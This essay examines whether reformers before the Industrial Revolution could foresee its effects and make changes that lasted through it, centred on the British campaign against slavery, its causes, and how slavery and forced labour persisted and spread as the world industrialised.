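Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and statesman, wanted to organise invention a century and a half before the first cotton mills. In *The Great Instauration* (1620), he proposed to restore the mind's command of nature, and thought it in the interest of "the present and future generations" to know his ideas. In *New Atlantis*, a fable published after his death, he described a college that investigates nature to produce "great and marvellous works for the benefit of men". These works include submarines and flying machines, and according to the preface most of them were within human power. Bacon also considered adding a set of laws for the best kind of commonwealth, but he left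 the book unfinished. He was right that organised research would greatly extend what people could do, but he did not say which machines would come first or how they would affect the people who worked them.

Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch scientist who invented the pendulum clock, was more specific. In the 1670s he designed an engine driven by exploding gunpowder, and he wrote of raising 3,000 pounds thirty feet. In 1673 he saw that an engine with enough power for its weight could do more than lift things, and he imagined using it in building, industry and transport, including flight. Historians still disagree about whether anyone could have built the full-sized engine. Gunpowder turned out to be the wrong fuel, but Huygens had the right general idea about forty years before Newcomen's steam engine. He predicted a set of machines but did not describe a society in which most people would live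 in cities and work for wages.

Quotations that look like early predictions can be misleading. In a famous passage, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon described self-propelled vehicles and flying machines that he believed earlier inventors had already built, though people often read the passage as a prophecy.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when Watt's engine was just coming into commercial use. His best-known example of high productivity is a pin workshop where ten men with fairly modest equipment make a great many pins by dividing up the work. He explained well how larger markets and finer specialisation make a country richer, but he did not predict that coal and steam would transform manufacturing. He did better at predicting America's growth, as he thought that in little more than a century it might produce more tax revenue than Britain. So a well-informed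 person could already guess that America would become very rich.

#### Condorcet's future

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, tried to describe the future as a whole. He wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest, and he died in a prison cell the year before it was published in 1795. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he argues that we can forecast human affairs from past experience much as we forecast natural events, so long as we claim no more certainty than our observations support.

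He expected looms and other machines to reduce the labour needed to make things, and smaller areas of land to feed more people. He expected medicine to lengthen lives and end contagious diseases. He wanted schooling for everyone and equal rights for women. He recommended using the probabilities of life and death to set up funds for the old, widows and orphans. He also thought that by the time a richer world risked having too many people, parents would see their duty as making their children happy rather than having as many as possible.

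Much of this is a fair description of a rich country today, although contagious diseases persist. Condorcet was much less successful at predicting what powerful people would do. He thought that Europeans would soon stop plundering Africa and Asia and become the "generous champions" of their liberation, but in the next century European states conquered nearly all of Africa. He expected sugar grown in Africa to end the slave trade. He thought that large differences in wealth would quickly disappear once bad laws stopped sustaining them. He also expected progress in the industrial arts to stop certain kinds of work from being unhealthy, but the early factory towns were notoriously unhealthy. He mentions looms, but not coal or steam.

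#### Malthus's sum

Three years later, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus replied to Condorcet and other optimists in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He reported that recent scientific discoveries and the French Revolution had persuaded many able men that they were entering a period "decisive of the future fate of mankind". So educated people in the 1790s were already arguing about whether a radically different future was coming. Malthus thought it was not, because he calculated that population, if unchecked, would grow faster than the food supply.

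He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as he believed the American one had, while food production can at best increase by the same *amount* every 25 years. He put the population of Britain at about seven million, with just enough food for everyone:

| Years from 1798 | Population if unchecked | People the food could support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million |
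| 50 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million |
| 100 | 112 million | 35 million |

Malthus argued that misery and vice would keep the population down to what the food supply allowed, so he did not expect it to reach 112 million. He also argued that no reform could relieve this pressure "even for a single century".

Malthus described the Malthusian trap accurately just as Britain was getting out of it. The first census, in 1801, counted about 10.5 million people in Great Britain, so his starting figure was too low. A century later there were about 37 million, close to his limit of 35 million, but most were much better off than their great-grandparents had been and ate a great deal of imported food. By then couples were also having fewer children, as Condorcet had suggested they would.

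Malthus made this mistake despite reasoning carefully. He accused Condorcet of inferring unlimited progress from a partial improvement whose limit nobody could determine. He wrote that someone who claims people will eventually turn into ostriches ought first to show that their necks have been getting longer. This is a sensible rule for avoiding fantasies, but in 1798 there was very little sign that living standards could keep rising for a century along with the population. Anyone who followed the rule would have missed the most important fact about the next hundred years.

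Malthus also used his argument to oppose poor relief, which he thought would only increase the number of poor people. Whether poor relief seemed helpful or harmful depended on his forecast, which was wrong.

### A campaigner for animals in 1800

In a thought experiment from 2026, a writer who is not a historian asks what somebody in Britain in 1800 could have predicted if she wanted to reduce animal suffering. This is a hard test, because industrialisation eventually changed the lives of animals at least as much as those of people. The dates given for the main reforms are correct, but two of the general claims are wrong. One is that hardly anyone in 1800 imagined a radically different future, which Condorcet and Malthus disprove. The other is that there was almost no organised campaigning, but opponents of the slave trade had set up a national committee in 1787.

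In 1800 nearly all of Britain's farm animals lived on small farms. Roughly half were sheep, kept mainly for wool. Steam engines drove some textile mills and ground some corn, but there were no railways. People watched cockfights as casually as they went to the pub. That year Parliament rejected a bill against bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull.

In 1800, the campaigner could not have foreseen factory farming. The first factory farms were almost 150 years away, and they depended on antibiotics and vitamins, which nobody had conceived of. She also could not have foreseen animal testing on its present scale. A few physiologists experimented on living animals, and one shocked London in 1824 by cutting open a live dog in public, but the pharmaceutical industry and research universities did not yet exist. Both practices now cause an enormous amount of suffering.

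Working horses are a more instructive case, because a clever person could have made the right prediction and still made the wrong decision. If steam engines can pull loads, horses should become obsolete, and eventually they did. But the railways first created more work for horses, since goods and passengers had to get to and from the stations. The number of horses did not start to fall until around the 1910s. If the campaigner had stopped campaigning for working horses in 1800 because she thought machines were about to solve the problem, she would have done so at the start of a century in which the number of horses grew.

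Someone in the 1700s could more easily have guessed that people would catch more fish and clear more forest, because the population was growing and ships were improving. She would still have been speculating, and she probably wouldn't have guessed that the catch would reach trillions of fish.

Nobody needed to know anything about steam to judge the animal welfare reforms that people actually made. In 1822 Parliament passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle and horses. In 1824 reformers founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and in 1835 Parliament banned cockpits and the baiting of animals. Baiting makes animals suffer whatever technology people use. The end of blood sports also owed more to changing moral attitudes than to any invention, so a campaigner who ignored technology altogether could have been right to target them.

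Even a small effect on factory farming could outweigh the direct benefit of the ban on baiting. Suppose the ban prevented one unit of suffering and factory farming causes a thousand. If the ban made factory farming just 0.2% worse, it did more harm than good. But the campaigner had no more reason to expect this than to expect the ban to make factory farming 0.2% better, so the two possibilities cancel. She could even claim a slight reason for optimism, because laws against cruelty establish that animals have some claim on us, and an organisation that enforces such laws can take up new abuses as they appear. The society founded in 1824 still exists, and it now campaigns about farming methods that its founders could not have imagined. But people in a country that has banned visible cruelty may feel that the problem has been dealt with, and pay less attention to how animals are treated out of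 sight. With these reasons on both sides, the campaigner would have faced complex cluelessness.

### Judging a reform without foreseeing the machines

The bull-baiting example illustrates the main reply to Garfinkel, which is that reformers do not have to know how the world will change, as long as their reform would be good in nearly all of the worlds that might result. The case against slavery was like this. Abolitionists won people over mostly with moral and religious arguments that slaves were human beings with the same claims as anyone else, not with predictions about the economy.

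Garfinkel answers this in his discussion of lock-in. If we fix some feature of the world while everything else changes dramatically, he says, it is really hard to guess what will be good under the new circumstances. This seems right for apprenticeship rules, poor relief systems and other reforms that, like the grain tariff, suit a particular kind of economy. But the objection is much weaker for reforms that protect people from things that would harm them in any economy. Being beaten, sold or imprisoned without trial would have been just as bad for a mill worker in 1850 as it was for a farm labourer in 1750.

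Even a reform of this second kind has side effects. For example, abolishing slavery in one country may move the sugar trade to another, and a freer people may be better at building empires. The reply is compatible with such effects. The reformer can still point to a definite benefit, and it is up to anyone who thinks the side effects will outweigh it to say which ones and why.

More attention to the future would not obviously have led to better choices. A calculating philanthropist in 1776 might well have decided that the planters were too powerful for a campaign against slavery to succeed, and spent the money on crop yields instead. Malthus, who thought about the long-run future more rigorously than almost anyone in his day, opposed poor relief.

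### Backing invention

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that in ancient times, helping innovators would have done far more for later generations than saving lives directly, and that a thoughtful person could have known this from the evidence available then.

Shulman's argument rests partly on how few people in antiquity worked on innovation. Today the world spends about 2% of its income on research and development, and in antiquity the share might have been a thousandth of that. Shulman guesses that someone working on innovation today contributes about ten times as much to technological progress as an average member of society, and that an ancient innovator's relative contribution was perhaps a hundred times greater than that. On these figures, supporting one ancient innovator did roughly a thousand times as much for long-run growth as saving the life of a random child. Even if this estimate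 is a hundred times too high, supporting the innovator would still have done more for growth.

Slow growth also made each improvement count for more. If an economy grows at a yearly rate *r*, an invention that raises productivity by a proportion *g* brings later progress forward by about

*g* / *r* years

Gaining one year of growth takes a 3% improvement when growth is 3% a year, but only a 0.1% improvement when growth is 0.1% a year, as it was for most of the agricultural era.

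Shulman concedes that no ancient could have estimated how far technology would eventually go. But the Romans saw foreign crops permanently improve their farming. Someone could have generalised from such cases and concluded that the expected benefit of technological progress was large, while admitting great uncertainty about its scale. Bacon did draw the general conclusion, and the founders of the Royal Society in 1660 took his imaginary college as a model.

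This is a good answer to Garfinkel, who listed faster growth as a possible strategy for 1750 but was unsure about it. It does not help much with Aird's question, because speeding up invention changes when industrialisation arrives. Nearly all of the later benefit therefore comes *through* the transition and does not count as a carry-over effect. The benefit is also only that inventions arrive sooner. If Newcomen had never lived, somebody else would probably have built a steam engine within a few decades.

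It is also less certain than it looks that faster progress is good, because it brings forward machine guns and factory farms as well as vaccines. While the Malthusian trap held, better technology mostly added people, so the value of ancient innovation depends partly on whether it is good for more people to exist. Shulman measures the benefit in years of human life, which counts extra people as good, but many philosophers would disagree.

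### Which effects were foreseeable?

People in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could foresee the general direction of technical change. Huygens expected engines to replace muscle, and Condorcet expected more goods and food from less work. Nobody reliably foresaw the pace of change or its indirect effects, such as the extra demand for horses. In 1800, nobody could have predicted entirely new practices such as factory farming. Any plan that depended on predicting such details was a gamble, including most plans for making industry itself go well.

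Even so, a reformer in 1780 who knew nothing about industry could have foreseen that some reforms would probably do good if their effects lasted. If a reform protected people or animals from harms that no economic change was likely to turn into benefits, the reformer could reasonably have put the chance that any effect that survived would be good well above one half. It was harder to predict whether a reform would survive industrialisation. Reformers could point to laws and religions that had lasted for centuries, but none of these had been through an industrial revolution.

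Condorcet had no such doubts about persistence. At the end of his chapter he describes the philosopher's pleasure in having done "a durable service, which no vicissitude will ever destroy". This states a belief in a carry-over effect about as clearly as anyone did at the time. But his confidence came from his theory that the progress of reason was bound to continue, and that theory also implies that each reformer mattered less, since slavery would eventually have ended without them.

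## Did campaigns end British slavery, or would it have ended anyway?

Like Condorcet, some later writers have thought that slavery would have ended without the reformers, though they have more often credited industry than reason. Historians have argued about this since the 1940s. Most who study abolition now reject the simplest economic explanation, but they agree much less about what would have happened without the campaigners.

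### From Germantown to the 1833 Act

In 1688 four settlers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a petition against slavery to their fellow Quakers, appealing to the Golden Rule. The local meeting passed it to a higher one, which passed it to the highest, which declined to give a judgment. Everyone then forgot about it until 1844, so it can have had very little influence of its own.

Many Quakers owned or traded slaves, but a minority kept objecting that this was incompatible with Quaker commitments to peace, simplicity and humility. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that the lack of a priesthood helped, because nobody had the authority to silence the objectors. The most conspicuous objector was Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) calls his methods guerrilla theatre.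 At a meeting in 1738, Lay ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice and splashed the slaveholders near him with the imitation blood. The Quakers disowned him. But in 1758, the year before he died, the Philadelphia Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and by 1776 they were expelling those who kept them.

So far the Quakers had mostly been reforming themselves. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, argued that everyone else should give up slavery too, and he sent pamphlets and books across the colonies and England. According to Brown, most antislavery writing over the next two decades took these works as its model. Thomas Clarkson drew on one of Benezet's books for a prize essay at Cambridge in 1785. Two years later he helped found the London committee that campaigned to end the slave trade, and nine of its twelve members were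 Quakers.

More than 500 mass petitions reached Parliament in 1792, and the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords let the matter drop. A conservative reaction against the French Revolution then held the campaign back for years. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an Act to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although most of the people the Act covered had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. For *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against the trade and slavery from 1788 to 1833. They cite an estimate by the historian Seymour Drescher that a fifth of British men over 15 signed one in 1833.

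### How much of this came before industrialisation?

Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to 1760, 27 years before the London committee first met in 1787. The cotton town of Manchester supplied more than 10,000 signatures for the first round of petitions. Clarkson and his allies were therefore campaigning during the transition, and only the Quaker agitation up to about 1760 came strictly before it. If the gradualists are right, the transition had barely started by 1787, since there were still no railways and few steam-powered mills. Even so, the campaigners already knew something about the industrial world, unlike Lay.

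If we count only work done before the transition, the case rests on the influence that passed from Lay's generation through Benezet to Clarkson. That influence was real, but it could easily have ended early. Brown says that when American Quakers asked English Quakers to lobby Parliament, the rich and well-connected Quakers of London refused at first because they did not want to attract attention. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slaves, others quickly suppressed the Quaker objectors.

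The early Quakers may also have been replaceable. Brown notes that Methodists and other evangelicals became frustrated with planters for keeping the gospel from their slaves. He thinks this frustration might have led to abolition even without the Quakers. How much credit Lay deserves for the 1833 act abolishing slavery therefore depends partly on how likely evangelicals were to start a similar campaign, and how much later they would have done so.

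### Did slavery stop paying?

Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for British industry, and that industrial capitalism then destroyed slavery once slavery was no longer useful to it. By then, he thought, the sugar colonies were in decline. After American independence, British opinion was also turning against the protected markets that kept planters rich. Williams was attacking a complacent story in which Britain had freed the slaves out of pure virtue. He accepted that there were sincere humanitarians, but argued that Parliament listened to them because abolition had become convenient.

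Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that abolition damaged a healthy slave economy rather than following from its decline. William MacAskill gives supporting evidence in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In the years before abolition, he writes, the British colonies grew more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Demand for slaves did not collapse after Britain left the trade, since ships took more Africans across the Atlantic between 1821 and 1830 than in any other decade except the 1780s. To persuade slaveholders to accept the 1833 Act, the government paid them £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's yearly spending, which it would hardly have needed to do if slavery had been about to end by itself.

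After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but thought Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between profits and the structural weaknesses of the slave colonies. Small, old colonies such as Barbados may have shaped people's image of slavery more than the booming new ones. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim that profits were declining, while the other half of his argument, about free-market ideas, proved more durable.

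Drescher's evidence shows that economic decline did not cause abolition in 1807, but not that slavery would have survived another century of industrialisation, which is what matters for Aird's question. A defender of Williams could argue that machines would eventually have made slavery unprofitable.

MacAskill and Brown both give good reasons to doubt that industry would have ended slavery quickly. MacAskill points out that people harvested cotton and sugar cane by hand for a very long time, and that machines only took over the cotton harvest across the American South after the Second World War. Enslaved people have also worked as craftsmen, clerks, servants and soldiers, and owners have used them for sex, so replacing field hands would not have removed every motive for owning people. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no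 longer paid, and that he sees no reason why it could not have lasted into the early twentieth century without the abolitionists. These points are much weaker evidence that slavery would have survived until 1950 or 2000.

### Manufacturers and their petitions

Industrialisation might also have helped to end slavery without making it unprofitable, by giving power to people who disliked it. Figueroa and Fouka tested this idea with petition data covering 9,134 English parishes. Towns that industrialised might have differed from others in many ways, so they looked for old or natural features that made industry more likely. One was underground coal, which became more valuable as the country burned more of it. The other was a fifteenth-century water mill, since early factories also ran on water power. As British industry grew, parishes with these advantages sent more petitions against slavery than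 others.

The researchers also studied a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester and matched some of the names on it with trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, and they tended to sign before merchants and lawyers. In Parliament in 1833, members with industrial interests were more likely to vote with the abolitionists on compensation and on the treatment of freed slaves. Only one manufacturer in the Commons had a known link to a plantation, compared with 30% of merchants and 7% of members with noble titles.

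Self-interest doesn't explain all of this. Few titled members owned slaves, yet if anything they leaned slightly against abolition. Manufacturers gained little directly from abolition, and their views on free trade did not explain their votes. But in speeches on all kinds of subjects, manufacturers used more language about fairness and harm. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry brought to prominence people who had both liberal values and little to lose from abolition.

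This is better evidence for a link between industry and abolition than Williams had, but it concerns support for a campaign that already existed. A Manchester manufacturer could sign a petition in 1806 because a committee had spent two decades making the slave trade a national issue. Industrialising parishes also sent more petitions about other causes, including parliamentary reform, so industry may have made people more politically active without making them especially concerned about slavery.

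The findings fit two very different views of the campaigners. In one, the new manufacturers would eventually have taken up the cause themselves, and the Quakers only made this happen sooner. In the other, the manufacturers would have petitioned about taxes and votes but ignored slavery, as rich and liberal people had done before. If the second view is right, the transition amplified the Quakers' work instead of erasing it. Aird's sceptics tend to overlook this possibility because they think of a transition mainly as something that earlier work has to survive.

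### The accidents of the American Revolution

Brown thinks the campaign was unlikely to start at all. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he asks why an antislavery movement emerged around the time of the American Revolution, given that people had known for centuries that slavery was hard to justify. Roman and medieval lawyers had called it contrary to nature. Educated Europeans had long talked about natural rights without applying them to Africans on plantations.

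As he explained to 80,000 Hours, the change came from the quarrel between Britain and its American colonists over laws made in London. The colonists appealed to their natural rights, and Benezet and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone. But by blaming each other, they made people see slavery as something that particular people had chosen to do rather than a fact of life, and opposing it became a way to show one's virtue. After Britain lost the war, some of its leading citizens wondered what had gone wrong with their empire, and the abolitionists could offer them a way to redeem it.

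The war also split the planters' lobby. If the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, more slaveholders would have had influence in London, and ministers would have been more afraid of offending them.

Brown thinks the movement's creation in the 1780s was the most surprising step, and that success became far more likely once it existed, because the campaigners kept a lobby going for nearly fifty years and were ready to use whatever luck came. They won in 1807 partly because William Pitt's death the year before had brought a sympathetic ministry to power, which lasted only about a year. They won in 1833 partly because the Reform Act of 1832, passed for other reasons, had changed the membership of Parliament. Brown admits that nobody can prove this account, and says historians still have work to do on the connection with industrialisation.

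MacAskill draws a bolder conclusion from Brown's work. He asks readers to take seriously the idea that slavery might still be legal and widespread today if history had gone differently. One of his reasons is that abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so we have no independent cases to compare. The founder of France's main antislavery society, for example, took the idea from a visit to London. France abolished colonial slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France only ended it for good in 1848. Ethiopia kept slavery until 1942 and Saudi Arabia until 1962.

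He also notes that Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and that the Soviet Union held millions in labour camps. This is strong evidence that an industrial economy can use forced labour on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that such a system would have lasted, because neither of these did.

The historian David Eltis, who takes a more moderate position, thinks the spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights were under pressure to be consistent. MacAskill replies that people can tolerate such contradictions for a long time. American liberals lived with military conscription until the 1970s, and the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in the United States still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Brown told Asterisk, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*,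 that he is now less sceptical than he was about the influence of the Enlightenment and of the new respect for feeling.

#### Objections to MacAskill

Some critics think MacAskill overstates the campaigners' importance. *What We Owe the Past*, in the journal Logos, accuses him of dismissing Williams to separate moral change from the history of capitalism. It objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn describes his own findings as consistent with the strong version of Williams's thesis. But Williams had two theses, and the one Blackburn was discussing is mainly the claim that slavery helped to finance British industry. Someone can accept that claim and still think economic decline did not cause abolition. The review's complaint that MacAskill leaves out Lay's hostility to market values is stronger. Lay wanted to overturn far more than slavery,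 and most of his programme failed.

Wyman-McCarthy mostly agrees with MacAskill, but notices that he and Brown mean different things by contingency. Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it. The difference matters a lot for carry-over effects. Suppose British abolition depended entirely on the accident of the American war, and a dozen groups were ready to take up the cause afterwards. Abolition would then be highly contingent, but none of the campaigners would have made much difference to it. For Aird's purposes, the campaigners' work has to be what stopped history from going another way.

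MacAskill is sometimes more cautious. In an interview quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he says abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent". A review in Asterisk of his book *What We Owe The Future* accepts that slavery could have lasted decades or even centuries longer, but doubts that its abolition counts as an achievement for longtermism on MacAskill's own terms. Aird thinks even a few decades would be enough.

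### Enslaved people's resistance

Most of this dispute is about free Britons rather than enslaved people. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill spends pages on Lay but never names Toussaint Louverture, the leading general of the Haitian Revolution. Schliesser thinks MacAskill writes as if moral persuasion had ended slavery, and plays down revolts, wars and payments to slaveholders.

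The Haitian Revolution began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, a French colony that Brown describes as the richest slave colony in the Americas at the time. Enslaved people rose up, destroyed plantations and forced French officials to declare slavery abolished in 1793. France abolished slavery by law in all its colonies the following year. The formerly enslaved people later defeated an army that Napoleon sent to restore French control, and Haiti became independent in 1804. They had freed themselves nearly thirty years before Britain's Parliament freed anyone in its colonies, in a country with no industrial economy and no parliamentary campaign. This is the clearest evidence that slavery could end without industrialisation. The revolt was also lucky, because the French Revolution had divided the people who would normally have crushed it.

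The effect on Britain is harder to judge. News of the violence helped opponents of abolition, who could blame it on antislavery talk. Brown argues that in France the violence permanently linked abolitionism with disorder. The revolt also ruined Britain's biggest competitor in sugar, which made the British colonies more profitable and their owners less willing to give up slaves. But it also showed governments that they could lose a slave colony to a revolt.

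The later revolt in Jamaica is more directly connected to British law. Around Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work, and many rebelled. The historian Michael Taylor, on whom MacAskill relies here, argues that the rebellion drew attention to slavery and helped persuade members of Parliament that keeping it would endanger the colonies. The new Parliament passed the Abolition Act less than two years after the rebellion began.

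MacAskill defends concentrating on Britons on the grounds that slaves had always resisted slavery, while people who benefited from it had hardly ever organised against it. Constant resistance cannot by itself explain why abolition came when it did. That is a reasonable point about timing, but it does not settle how much credit the British campaigners deserve. If further revolts would have made the colonies ungovernable by 1850, slaves would have ended British slavery by themselves within a couple of decades. Resistance and petitions may also have depended on each other. The Jamaican rebels had heard of the campaign in London, and many believed that the king had already freed them.

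### What the campaigners changed

Even if British slavery would have ended anyway, it matters when. The 1833 Act applied to roughly 800,000 people. If we assume that their number would have stayed the same, and count from the end of apprenticeship in 1838, we can work out how many years of slavery the campaigners prevented on different views of what would otherwise have happened:

| Slavery would otherwise have ended in | Delay avoided | Years of slavery prevented |
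|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 22 years | 18 million |
| 1888, as in Brazil | 50 years | 40 million |
| 1910 | 72 years | 58 million |

The first row fits the view that industry or revolts would soon have ended slavery anyway. The last row fits Brown's view that slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century. MacAskill's more extreme possibility has no end date, so it would not fit in the table.

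All of these years fall after 1830, the conventional end of the Industrial Revolution. So even if the campaigners only changed the date, as the first row assumes, they made a very large difference to the industrial world for two decades. Their effect would be close to zero only if slavery would have ended by about 1840 without them, which Drescher's evidence makes hard to believe.

The campaigners of 1787 and after deserve most of the credit for this, along with the enslaved people whose revolts helped them. Lay's generation, which worked before the transition, deserves only part of it. Suppose that the early Quakers raised the chance of abolition in the 1830s by five percentage points, and that it would otherwise have come fifty years later. Their expected contribution would then be 5% of 40 million years of slavery, or two million years prevented. The five points are invented, and nobody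 in 1750 could have calculated the real figure, because it depended on a war that had not yet happened and on factories that hardly anyone imagined.

The more the outcome depended on such accidents, the less anyone could have foreseen it. Brown's view therefore supports Aird's argument by giving the campaigners more credit for what happened, but weakens it because an observer in 1750 should have thought their success unlikely. Lay could still reasonably believe that he was making abolition more likely, and if abolition is good, that is enough for his work to have had positive expected value. Even campaigners who were close to winning did not expect to win soon. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

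## What happened to the effects of abolition as the world industrialised?

Buxton's seventy years would have ended in 1894. By then slavery was over in the British colonies and the rest of the Americas, where Brazil was the last country to abolish it, in 1888. But slavery grew for much of those seventy years. More people were enslaved in the Americas in 1860 than when the London committee first met in 1787, and British factories were one of the main reasons.

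### Cotton and the second slavery

Spinning machines allowed British mills to use far more raw cotton than their old suppliers could send. According to an essay on the website of IBW21, a Black advocacy organisation in the United States, merchants could not get peasants in the Ottoman Empire, Africa and India to grow only cotton, so they turned to slave plantations, first in the West Indies and Brazil and from the 1790s mainly in the United States.

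American planters struggled to clean the cotton that grew well inland, because its seeds clung to the fibre. In 1793 Eli Whitney, staying on a plantation near Savannah, Georgia, built the cotton gin, a machine that pulled the fibre away from the seeds. He claimed that one man and a horse could do more with it than fifty men using the old methods. The gin cleaned cotton but did not plant or pick it, so it made field hands more valuable.

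According to census figures in the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S*, the number of slaves in the United States grew from 697,621 in 1790 to 3,953,760 in 1860, or about 2.5% a year. Nearly all of this growth came from births. Over the same period, about a million enslaved people were forced to move from the coast to newer plantations further west. Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, complains that historians have written little about the connection between these plantations and the textile industry. The connection was direct, since the people of Manchester, who had signed many petitions against the slave trade, made their living by spinning slave-grown cotton.

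The historian Dale Tomich called this expansion the "second slavery". *The Second Slavery and World Capitalism* (Tomich, 2017) identifies three new zones, which grew cotton in the American South, sugar in Cuba and coffee in Brazil. The older slave colonies had depended on European governments and protected markets. Planters in these zones had much more political power, as well as steam engines, railways and plenty of land. Blackburn (2017), in *Why the Second Slavery?*, concludes that industrialisation "intensified and spread" slavery. Free trade ruined some planters in the British and French islands, but it opened larger markets to those in the new zones.

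| Enslaved people | 1820 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.54 million | 3.95 million |
| Brazil | 1.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Cuba | 0.35 million | 0.40 million |
| Total | 3.0 million | 5.4 million |

The figures for Brazil and Cuba come from Blackburn, who calls them rough. They understate how much slavery expanded in both places, because deaths on the plantations outnumbered births and owners relied on new captives from Africa. Even so, the number of enslaved people in the three countries rose by about 2.4 million, three times the number Britain freed in the 1830s.

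This growth does not cancel the effect of British abolition. The Caribbean colonies would presumably have had their own sugar boom if Britain had kept importing slaves. British abolition lasted through industrialisation, but industry expanded slavery in places that British law did not reach.

### Sixty years of patrols

Parliament's 1807 ban on the slave trade applied only to British subjects and ships, so foreign traders took over much of the business. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. It estimates that European colonies, the United States and Brazil imported 771,000 people in the 1790s, and that ships carried an average of 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850. MacAskill's claim that the 1820s were among the busiest decades ever implies a smaller fall. Sugar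 production also shifted to competing slave economies, where output more than tripled in the 35 years after the ban, while output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter.

Britain therefore set out to stop other countries' slave trades. Its navy kept a squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869, but international law allowed merchant ships to sail freely in peacetime, and slavers could escape a search by changing flags. British diplomats had to bribe or bully one government after another into allowing searches. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. Brazil began to enforce its own ban on slave imports after a short conflict in 1850, and Cuba did the same in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade, and French and American decisions with eliminating the rest.

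They estimate that through all this Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The naval, legal and diplomatic effort cost only 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slaveholders 0.09%. The largest items are business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54% for exports to the West Indies. The items in their table add up to 1.95%, which is 0.17 percentage points above the stated total, and that gap equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa. Both totals depend on a guess about how much Britain would have traded without abolition.

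The patrols against the slave trade are an unusually well-documented case of an effect that lasted because people kept renewing it. In 1850, opponents of the patrols forced a vote on withdrawing the squadron, and lost. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that members who supported the patrols did so mainly out of principled opposition to the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on party politics. Religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, were a minority, but they often held the balance between the two main parties, so it was safer for a government to continue the patrols than to stop them. By the 1840s, habit and national prestige may have helped too. These explanations are compatible, since a committed minority has more power when the parties are evenly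 matched.

The campaign had side effects that nobody could have weighed in 1807. French anger about searches helped drive France and Britain apart in the 1840s. Britain then moved closer to Russia, which Kaufmann and Pape think made the Tsar overconfident and so contributed to the Crimean War. The naval stations in West Africa at first had almost no use beyond the campaign, but in the 1880s some became convenient entry points for conquest. Kaufmann and Pape say nobody could have foreseen this even in 1860.

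### From national law to international law

Britain's network of treaties outlasted the squadron. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), it was one of the first international treaty regimes and stretched from Europe across the Americas and the Arab world to both coasts of Africa. From the mid-1840s, governments increasingly condemned slavery as a "crime against humanity". In 1926 members of the League of Nations agreed a convention committing them to abolish slavery in all its forms, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights repeated the prohibition in 1948. The regime also established the idea that outsiders may use force for a humanitarian purpose. Whether that was a good precedent is disputed, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the British campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

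The law prohibited owning people, but employers and governments found other ways to make them work. After 1834, planters in Mauritius, Trinidad and British Guiana brought in indentured labourers, mostly from India, who signed contracts for a fixed number of years and could go to prison for leaving early. More than a million Indians had gone abroad under such contracts by the time Britain stopped the system in 1917. Many did not understand the contracts they had agreed to. Unlike slaves, they were free when their contracts ended, and their children were not anyone's property.

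Colonial rule in Africa was often worse. King Leopold II of Belgium hosted an international conference against the slave trade in 1889, while his Congo Free State was forcing Africans to supply it with ivory and later rubber. Soldiers killed or mutilated many who did not bring enough. France allowed forced labour in its African colonies until 1946. Antislavery helped to justify conquest in these cases, and the conquerors then introduced forced labour.

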